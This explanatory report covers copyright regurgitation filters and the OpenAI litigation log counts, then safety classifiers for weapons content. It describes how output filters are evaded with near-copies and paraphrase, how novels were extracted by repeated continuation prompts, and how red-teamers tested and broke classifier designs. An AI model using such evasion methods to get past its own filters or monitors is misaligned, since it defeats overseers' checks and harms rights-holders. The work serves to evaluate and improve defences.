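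Copilot's filter also missed near-copies in 2022. Given the beginning of widely copied text, Copilot sometimes continued it with changed capitals, small errors or different spacing, and the filter did not block it. Ippolito and colleagues also found that asking for text in a different style could defeat exact matching.

Two later evaluations reached similar conclusions about MemFree. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that it reduced regurgitation of books and news articles but could not completely prevent it. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that MemFree's outputs were only slightly further from the original text, in Levenshtein distance, than unfiltered ones.

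### Most of a novel on a plain request

These experiments used open models and mostly short passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed these instructions, but the other two models did not at first.

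A score for 50-token continuations doesn't work for a whole novel, because the model may skip a paragraph, repeat a page or diverge from the text. The researchers therefore defined near-verbatim recall, which resembles the seed-and-extend matching in plagiarism software. Their program first finds all exact matches that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins matches separated by no more than two words, then drops anything shorter than 20 words. Next it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and drops anything shorter than 100 words. Both joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to be similar in length.

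near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

Near-verbatim recall doesn't count the words in the gaps between matches. If a model reproduced a book but changed every tenth word, as MemFree might force it to, its recall would be 90%. The measure is also conservative because it ignores short matches and can miss passages that appear out of order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* near-verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The longest block was 9,070 words for Gemini and 6,337 for Grok. The requests cost $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok.

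Most of the other experiments yielded 10% or less. The researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, and they tuned the settings for each model, so a typical book would probably yield less. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text, though. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

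Google's recitation check cut off Gemini in some early runs, but with other settings the researchers still obtained most of the Harry Potter novel. Developers have reported that the same check stops harmless answers such as lists of cities. It therefore makes both kinds of error, and lowering its threshold to catch more copies would probably block more harmless answers. (OpenAI's output filter is covered below.)

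### Looser matching and rewriting

The easiest improvement is to clean the text before comparing it, as plagiarism detectors do. A filter that ignored spaces, punctuation and capitalization would catch the *Gatsby* passage with the extra space after a dash, but not a passage with a swapped word.

A Bloom filter can't search for near matches, because changing one token gives the run entirely different hashes. Storing all the variants isn't possible either, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Storing shorter runs would force the model to change more of a passage. With five-token runs, it could keep at most 80% of a stored passage instead of 90%. But five-token runs are often stock phrases, so the filter would also interfere with more original writing.

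Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which can align two texts despite small changes. A monitor using these methods would need to store the protected texts, and comparing texts takes more computing than a Bloom filter look-up, but the monitor could show a reviewer the matching source. A Bloom filter can show only that a run of text is probably somewhere in the collection, which gives a reviewer little more evidence than an AI-writing score does.

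Fuzzy matching also needs a threshold, and Ippolito and colleagues warn that blocking every output above their BLEU threshold of 0.75 could cause many false positives. Work cited in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) argues that comparing embeddings can reveal copying that string measures miss, but in the PAN competitions embeddings did not reliably separate copies from other texts on the same subject.

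BloomScrub, a system by Zhang and colleagues, applies a Bloom filter only after the model has finished an answer. It looks up every run of 25 characters in the filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a set length, a second model receives the list of quotations and rewrites the answer to avoid them. The system repeats these steps until the answer passes. If it runs out of attempts, it can refuse to answer.

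They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained further on two collections of news articles so that it would memorise them. About 20% of its unprotected answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, compared with at most 0.1% after rewriting. The table shows the longest passage, in characters, that any answer shared with the original continuation.

| | New York Times articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
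|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

The system had more difficulty with short quotations. When it could not refuse to answer, 10.9% of its answers in the first collection and 5.6% in the second still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters. These quotations often included long names that the second model could not sensibly reword, such as a church's 62-character name. Allowing refusals removed all such quotations but made the answers slightly less relevant on average.

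Rewriting hardly affected the model's ability to answer factual questions about the articles. Its main drawback is delay, because every rewrite requires another model run and the user can't see the answer until it passes the filter. Rewriting also turns a verbatim copy into a paraphrase, the form of copying that text matching is worst at finding. Zhang and colleagues call paraphrased copying an open problem.

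### Steering the model away from memorised text

Another approach needs no list of protected texts. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a capable model with a smaller "safe" one that has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. At every step, they combine the two models' probabilities for each possible token:

combined probability ∝ (safe model's probability)^w × (capable model's probability)^(1 − w)

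The system chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, so that the combined probabilities stay within a set distance of the safe model's. This limit doesn't restrict the capable model where the two models agree, but it gives the safe model more weight where they disagree sharply, as they do in the middle of a memorised novel.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the capable model gives the memorised one a probability of 99% while the safe model gives it 5%. With w = 0.5, the combined probability is about 70%. If this happened at every step, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly would fall from about 60% to about one in 77 million.

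He and colleagues tested the method with six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright. At best, it removed 75% of the difference in copying between the capable model and the safe one, while the text remained nearly as fluent and accurate. Generation took about 10% longer when a 70-billion-parameter model was paired with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model.

The safe model also has to be free of protected text, which is hard to guarantee. Wei and colleagues point out that a company can buy a licence to a website's posts without knowing whether users copied them from somewhere else.

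### Training against reproduction

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, change the model itself. They find 16,000 passages that the model reproduces almost exactly and have a larger model paraphrase each one. They then train the original model to prefer the paraphrase to the memorised passage. In a second version, an instruction in the prompt specifies whether copying is allowed, and they train the model to prefer the memorised passage when it is.

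The table shows the results for two models with 8 billion parameters. For web pages and books, the figures are the percentage of passages for which the model reproduced more than half of the original continuation in order. For creative writing, they are the percentage of 11-word runs that also occur in the Pile. The last column shows how often the model could recite the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request.

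| | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1, after ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3, before | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3, after ParaPO, copying forbidden | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Tulu 3, after ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

The basic version nearly eliminated copying from books, but the model also lost almost all its ability to quote. The version with an instruction kept that ability when copying was allowed. When copying was forbidden, the model's score on one test of following instructions fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

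Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts, had a narrower effect. It reduced Llama's copying from the targeted books to almost nothing but left copying in creative writing about the same. ParaPO worked much less well when Chen and colleagues used random passages instead of memorised ones. They did not test any model with more than 8 billion parameters, although larger models memorise more. ParaPO could also make monitoring harder, because it rewards the model for paraphrasing memorised text and the paraphrase may still follow its source closely.

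### Removing duplicates before training

Developers can also reduce memorisation by removing repeated text from the training data. As GitHub found with Copilot, models mostly memorise passages that appear there many times. Unlike a filter, removing duplicates doesn't interfere with the model's answers. It also doesn't require running a second model while text is being generated.

But removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that the model won't memorize the remaining copy. The four exact copies that got past MemFree all came from text that was relatively rare in the Pile. Exact matching also misses near-copies in training data, just as it does in an output filter, so two editions of a novel with different punctuation don't count as duplicates. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* suggests that training on several editions may be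 one reason Llama 2 reproduced so many variants of *Gatsby*.

A stronger method, differentially private training, limits how much any single example can influence the model. According to Ippolito and colleagues, it made models noticeably worse, and no leading large language model used it in 2022. Both methods also require training a new model, whereas a company can add a newly protected text to an output filter without changing the model.

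## OpenAI's output filter and the count of copied text in ChatGPT logs

Ippolito and colleagues could document MemFree in full because they built it for research. Companies say much less about the filters on their chatbots, but lawsuits have forced OpenAI to describe one. Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft before Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York. The authors' case covers 212 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The news cases began with The New York Times's suit and cover more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

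In September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The defendants' filings describe the filter and report how often ChatGPT gave users copied text in real conversations. All of these filings are arguments meant to win the case, and the public versions are partly redacted.

### How OpenAI chose what to block

In its brief in the books case, OpenAI (2026) lists four measures against regurgitation. It removes repeated passages from the training data, adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The fourth measure, which it calls a fail-safe, is a filter that screens the output as the model generates it.

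The training data contains hundreds of billions or even trillions of words, and OpenAI considered it infeasible to check every output against all of it. The filter therefore holds only a subset of training sequences, stored in a Bloom filter like MemFree's. OpenAI chose them by running internal tests to find the sequences its models were most prone to regurgitate.

Ippolito and colleagues chose the passages in MemFree's index by frequency alone. OpenAI's method is more direct, because a model doesn't memorise every repeated passage. A smaller index also contains fewer ordinary phrases that the filter could block by mistake.

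The publishers describe what appears to be the same work in a July 2026 motion. They say a group at OpenAI called Project Giraffe searched the training data for Times articles, kept those whose "regurgitation likelihood" was above a threshold, and removed the rest (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The threshold is not public.

This way of choosing sequences can miss several kinds of copying. A passage that falls below the threshold may still reach users. For example, if OpenAI left out every passage that the model reproduced in fewer than 1% of attempts, one of those passages could still appear almost 100 times in 10,000 requests. The tests can also miss passages that the model reproduces only in response to prompts nobody tried.

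Larger models memorise more, so an index based on tests of a small model would miss many passages that a larger one can reproduce. OpenAI doesn't say in the brief how often it repeats its tests. A changed word can also let an indexed passage through the filter, as it did with MemFree.

An index of training sequences also won't cover the web pages that ChatGPT fetches to answer a question, such as a news story published that morning. OpenAI's brief in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), describes a separate safeguard for web searches that limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

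Tests for regurgitation can also flag harmless text. OpenAI points out that training gives a model no way to distinguish a common idiom or a public-domain speech from a popular copyrighted passage. The tests would therefore flag the Gettysburg Address as readily as a much-quoted page from a novel. Someone has to remove the harmless texts from the index, or the filter will block them. GitHub had the same problem with licence texts and lists of prime numbers.

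OpenAI calls its four measures "highly effective", but it gives neither the filter's recall nor its false positive rate. Its evidence is the small number of copies that experts found in ChatGPT's logs.

### The counts from real conversations

OpenAI turned over 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news cases, with identifying details removed. Its expert searched them for the publishers' articles and the authors' books. The authors' side searched a larger set that overlapped with this one. Microsoft (2026) reports a count by Shawn Shan, an expert for the authors, for its Copilot chatbot (a separate product from GitHub's coding assistant).

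| Product and works | Who counted | Conversations | Cases found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| ChatGPT, books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| ChatGPT, books | Authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |
| Copilot, books | Authors' expert | 8.2 million | 24 | 0.00029% |

All four figures come from the defendants' briefs, including those the authors' side produced. For the news articles, OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

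These rates depend on whether the unit is a conversation or an output, because a conversation usually contains several outputs. OpenAI's expert found the 14 book cases among 95 million outputs. The 0.00007% rate is the share of conversations, and the share of outputs is about a fifth of that. The 14 cases include near-verbatim copies, while OpenAI describes the 24 news cases as verbatim.

The copied passages were mostly short. Twelve of the 14 book cases had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. In the news cases, the longest passages OpenAI mentions had 29 and 43 words. OpenAI says none of the 14 book cases exceeded 0.017% of a book. That figure looks too low, because 122 words would be 0.017% of a book with about 718,000 words, and by OpenAI's own numbers *A Game of Thrones* has only about 306,000.

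OpenAI's expert also reviewed the 68 alleged cases in both sides' opening reports, which covered 108 million conversations. The expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases. This suggests that most of these users knew which text they were getting, and perhaps had asked for it.

Even a low rate of copying can produce many copies across enough conversations. The publishers say OpenAI has put tens of billions of conversations into compressed storage. At a rate of 0.00012%, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 copied news passages, most of them no longer than a sentence or two.

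The Copilot figure is harder to interpret because of how Microsoft selected the logs. Microsoft gave the publishers' expert 8.2 million logs containing keywords related to the publishers' websites, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. It argues that these logs were the most likely to contain the publishers' work. The authors' expert also searched 8.2 million Copilot conversations, so these are probably the same logs. If so, Microsoft had selected them for news, and they would be a poor place to look for passages from novels. Shan found no copied text from 202 of the 212 books.

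### Copying on demand

The experts also tried to make the models reproduce text from the books. Shan, the authors' expert, gave OpenAI's models passages from the books, often hundreds of words long, and told them to continue. Fewer than 1% of about 5.3 million attempts produced a match of 30 words, according to Microsoft. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book.

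Experts for three groups of publishers used more than 250 million prompts, some on unreleased OpenAI models and with settings that ChatGPT's users can't change. OpenAI says the experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles. If these publishers own nearly all of the 10.8 million articles, 2.6% would be about 280,000 articles. OpenAI also says that experts in the Google Books case extracted 16% of a book, and the court still found fair use.

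OpenAI's expert ran two smaller studies. In one, more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles yielded an average of 2.3% of the articles' content. In the other, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 outputs, with no regurgitation. At 95% confidence, zero cases in 68,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 23,000. The rate in the logs was about one in 830,000 conversations, so the second study was far too small to confirm it.

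Forced prompts show what a determined person can get out of a model, which is a minimum for what it has memorised. Logs record what ordinary users receive, and they may contain little copied text even if the model has memorised a great deal, because few people ask for it.

### The base rate for a monitor

Regurgitation is far rarer in these logs than plagiarism is in student essays, so high precision is very hard to achieve. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly the rate at which GitHub's 2021 search flagged harmless code, would raise about 20,000 false flags across the 20 million conversations. Even if it also found all 24 news cases, only about one flag in 830 would be correct.

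If a reviewer took a minute to dismiss each false flag, as the reader at the genetics journal did, dismissing them all would take more than 330 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00012%, or one false flag per 830,000 conversations.

No one reviews the decisions of a filter that acts during generation, so its mistakes affect users directly. At these rates, it would wrongly interfere with about 20,000 conversations to stop 24 short passages. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the filter does. Users may not notice if it replaces one token, as MemFree does, but they will notice if it cuts off an answer. OpenAI doesn't say in its briefs which of these its filter does.

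But the calculation understates how well a filter performs if it was already running, because the 24 cases would then be only those it had missed. The number it had caught depends on its recall, which is unknown. The table shows three possibilities, all with 24 missed cases and 20,000 false flags.

| Recall | Cases before filtering | Cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 24 | 0.1% |
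| 90% | 240 | 216 | about 1% |
| 99% | 2,400 | 2,376 | about 11% |

A low count in the logs could therefore mean that the model rarely reproduces its training text or that the filter works well. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by looking at conversations from before the filter existed.

### The logs from before the filter

In March 2026, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million such logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had gathered for Project Giraffe. OpenAI had the larger one by June 2023.

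The authors' side searched 108 million logs, which matches the total of the 88 million logs and the 20 million in the sample. Its 31 cases therefore seem to include any that it found from before the filter. Even if all 31 came from the 88 million earlier logs, the rate there would be 0.000035%, half the rate that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. If all 68 alleged news cases came from the earlier logs, the rate there would also be lower, at about 0.00008% compared with 0.00012% in the sample.

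On these counts, the earlier logs don't contain much more regurgitation than the later ones, so the filter probably wasn't stopping most of it. It is more likely that few people ask ChatGPT for passages from these works, or that its training to refuse such requests already worked.

This is only a rough comparison. The experts may have used different rules for what counts as a match, and the publishers were planning a further expert report. OpenAI told the court that the earlier collections were incomplete and not representative. The sample may also include some conversations from before the filter, since the publishers had asked for logs from December 2022 onwards. An expert could settle the question by applying one matching rule to both sets and sorting the results by date.

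### The dispute over the sample

The publishers say the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. They first asked for 120 million, and say they accepted fewer because OpenAI claimed it could not easily search its logs. According to their motion, an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that the company had been able to search large collections of conversations all along.

They also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after The Times sued, and of continuing to do so after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to keep them. Some were temporary chats, and users had deleted others. People who want to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to delete a conversation or use a temporary one, so the deleted conversations could contain more copying than their number suggests.

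The publishers say OpenAI replaced 10% of the conversations they had selected for the sample. It replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error, though these two figures add up to closer to 9%. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

The replacements alone could hardly turn a tiny rate into a large one. Even if the two million missing conversations had contained copied news at 100 times the rate in the rest, they would have added about 240 cases, and the overall rate would still be about one in 76,000. The loss matters more for the publishers' claims about web search, because the 88 million earlier logs contain no searches and can't replace the missing ones.

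Redactions could also lower the count. When OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the sample unusable, and in January 2026 OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say this version still hides many names and web addresses, including their own names. A redaction breaks a match just as a changed word does, so a search that requires 30 matching words in a row can miss a 50-word copy with one name redacted near the middle.

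OpenAI defended its conduct mainly by citing privacy and cost. In May 2025 it objected that keeping every log was disproportionate to the needs of the case, according to an order of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). In a November letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant. In December, OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to stop the handover because the logs contained private information, but Stein refused in January 2026.

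OpenAI told the court that the Project Giraffe analysis addressed a different but closely related question from the publishers'. It also said that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample and so added nothing new. That is hard to reconcile with its other claim that those conversations were not representative.

The publishers have asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the sample and by treating as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial and systematic regurgitation. These sanctions would penalize OpenAI for its conduct, so it would lose its main evidence that regurgitation is rare even if the count is right. The publishers' claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs are on hold until the court decides.

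The authors have also filed for summary judgment, according to the Authors Guild (2026). OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in 20 million when it opposed the publishers' motion on 23 October 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court had not ruled by then.

### How the match length changes the rate

Aerni and colleagues found that up to 15% of the text in chatbots' answers overlaps with text on the web. This figure and the rate of 0.00012% can both be right because they measure different things.

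Aerni and colleagues counted any stretch of at least 50 characters, or about eight to ten English words, that also appeared in a large collection of text from all over the web. The sentence about the flood has 93 characters, so an exact copy of it would count, but its 17 words would fall well short of a 30-word test. The experts in New York searched only for the works in the lawsuits. They also counted conversations, whereas Aerni and colleagues measured the share of the text that overlapped. A conversation with one copied sentence in a thousand words adds very little to that share but counts in full in the experts' measure.

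Many 50-character matches are stock phrases. To find out how much overlap is normal, Aerni and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with text that people had written for the same kinds of task. The human texts overlapped with the web far less, so stock phrases, which people use too, can't explain all of the chatbots' overlap. In the worst cases, an entire answer already existed online. Asking the models to be original reduced the average overlap but did not prevent these extreme cases.

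This human baseline provides a comparison for chatbots, as Citron and Ginsparg's study did for arXiv. The counts in the lawsuits have no such baseline, because nobody has reported how often people quote 30 words from these books and articles in 20 million of their own conversations. People may well do so more often than ChatGPT does.

The count of copied text in Copilot's logs also depends heavily on how many matching words a test requires. Shan's 24 cases each had 30 matching words. In the news cases, a test that required only 16 found far more matches. Some of that difference must come from the logs, which Microsoft had selected for their connection to news sites.

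The publishers chose match lengths for a different purpose, to prove that an article was in the training data. PPC Land reports that The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles that share a run of 16 words with the defendants' copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it. The publishers remove quotations before comparing the texts, as in a careful plagiarism check. A jury would decide about articles that miss either threshold, so the publishers rely on software alone only for the clearest matches.

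Copyright law doesn't set a number of copied words that counts as infringement. A court asks whether two works are substantially similar, which can include a close retelling. In 2025 the New York court refused to dismiss the authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs because a jury could find the outputs substantially similar to the books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In the news cases, the court ruled that works aren't substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. A detailed plot summary may therefore infringe without containing any copied sentences, and neither the log counts nor a Bloom filter would detect it.

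### What a filter is worth in court

OpenAI argues that its filter is evidence of a purpose that supports fair use, because a company that works to prevent regurgitation must want its models to write new text. It also cites the Turnitin ruling, *A.V. v. iParadigms*, as an example of copying that did not give the public access to the copies. The comparison holds only to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards work, because Turnitin compared the students' papers by computer, while ChatGPT writes text for the public to read.

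An output filter has already helped Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025. Judge William Alsup noted that the company had placed software between its model and the public to filter requests and answers. The authors who sued did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. Nobody had to prove how well the filter worked, because the authors had not challenged it.

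*Kadrey v. Meta* was decided two days later on other evidence. Meta had trained its Llama models not to regurgitate training text, and an expert who tried to extract the authors' books got no more than about 50 words from any of them. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown more than speculative harm to their market. The safeguards mattered because a model that outputs at most about 50 words of a book can't replace it.

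The Munich court took a stricter view in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for these outputs. It also held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. On that reasoning, even a perfect output filter would prevent only the infringing outputs, because the model would still contain the lyrics. But Microsoft argues in New York that a finished model consists of mathematical parameters and contains no copies.

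The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on copyright. Companies that sign it promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training text in an infringing way, and they must forbid infringing uses in their terms. The code doesn't require an output filter or set a match length, a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. A company could instead try to comply by removing duplicates from its training data or training its model to refuse.

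The commitment applies whether the company runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another business. A filter on OpenAI's servers doesn't cover a model that someone else runs, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out, so the safeguards for those models have to be in the weights.

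## Classifiers that screen live chatbot traffic for dangerous content

OpenAI's filter can block a passage because it has that passage in its index. Instructions for making a chemical weapon have no fixed wording, so companies use classifiers to look for dangerous content instead. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described its classifiers in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor. The classifiers guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

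### From written rules to training examples

A classifier needs many labelled examples, but few real conversations are about building weapons. Anthropic therefore writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and has language models produce the examples. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while purifying restricted chemicals is not.

For each category, a model without safety training writes requests, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes refusals. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains an existing Claude model further on the whole collection.

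Because the labels follow from the rules, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples. The permitted categories are meant to limit false alarms. An early prototype tuned for strong protection refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic then added many more permitted categories, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the examples more. The classifiers, retrained for the same group of weapons, refused about 1.74%.

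### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The first version has two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the answer. After each token of the answer, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

One high estimate ends an answer, so a longer answer gives the classifier, like a Bloom filter, more chances to raise a false alarm. The rest of the software also has to act on the flag. During testing, an implementation error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

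The successor evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in reply to a particular question. It also adds a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers the model produces for each token as it writes. The probe takes much less computation than a separate classifier because no second model has to process the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

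The probe is trained on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't end an answer. Suppose it gives fifteen tokens a score of −4 and one token a score of +6, and converts a score z into a probability of harm with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The odd token alone would get a probability of 99.8%. The average of all sixteen scores is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3%.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would raise the probe's harm scores for such openings. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a high score in a harmless exchange.

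In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Passing an exchange to the second stage doesn't interrupt the user, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first check that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples.

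### Refusals, cost and detection

Sharma and colleagues tested the first version of the classifiers with rules that covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The guarded system blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for a model that relied on its safety training alone. Anthropic wrote these attacks itself, using techniques it had left out of the classifiers' training.

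Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, starting with their own version of the 2025 system. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
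|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

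The improvement in detection is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were no better than the first design, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The counts also depend on who does the testing. Using automated tools and considerable effort, experts outside the bounty programme broke the third design on all its target questions after the paid testers had failed to. None of these figures measures recall on real misuse, since nobody knows how many dangerous requests the systems missed in ordinary traffic.

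Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 2025-style design in the table refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a drop of about a third. Different rules, thresholds and traffic probably explain most of the rest of the drop. The two intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The units differ too, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries, and a conversation may contain many queries.

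### What a refusal rate can show

Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, which includes any dangerous ones:

refusal rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, correct refusals make up at most 0.001% of traffic, so nearly all of the 0.05% of queries refused must be false alarms. If one query in 5,000 is dangerous and the system catches them all, the false positive rate is about 0.03%. The refusal rate is therefore roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate when dangerous queries are rare. Someone would have to read a sample of the refused queries to get a closer estimate.

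As with AI-writing detectors, a low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. The later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Reading the refused queries may not show whether they were harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose research could support developing biological weapons. According to McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. It published five case studies, all about working scientists. One scientist had asked for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades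 immunity.

Anthropic said it could not be certain whether the scientists intended harm or were doing legitimate research. But the scientists had bypassed regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work, so the company had grounds to act either way. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily, without legal rules on such use.

These cases can't be counted as confirmed detections or confirmed false alarms. A similar uncertainty would affect a cybersecurity classifier, since the same network test can be an attack or a job the network's owner has paid for. Companies can avoid some wrongful blocks by checking users' identities in advance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access programme among the measures for the model.

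### Adding a second check

A false positive rate of 0.05% is far below that of most plagiarism detectors, but dangerous conversations are far rarer than plagiarised essays. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous. A first check catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. A second check examines only the flagged conversations, where it catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

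| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 95 | about 86 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 5,000 | about 50 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 63% |

The second check wrongly clears nine or ten dangerous conversations but removes 99% of the false alarms. Reviewers who checked every flag would read about 135 conversations instead of 5,100.

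This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, which they may not. A toxicology student's question about nerve agents can trigger both checks because it resembles a dangerous request. The second check's 1% rate applies to harmless conversations in general, but the only harmless conversations it receives are the 5,000 that the first check wrongly flagged. In the worst case, it flags all of them again, and precision stays at about 2%.

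Anthropic has published results for a cascade in Claude Code, its programming agent. In auto mode, classifiers decide whether the agent may run a risky command. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the commands the first one flagged.

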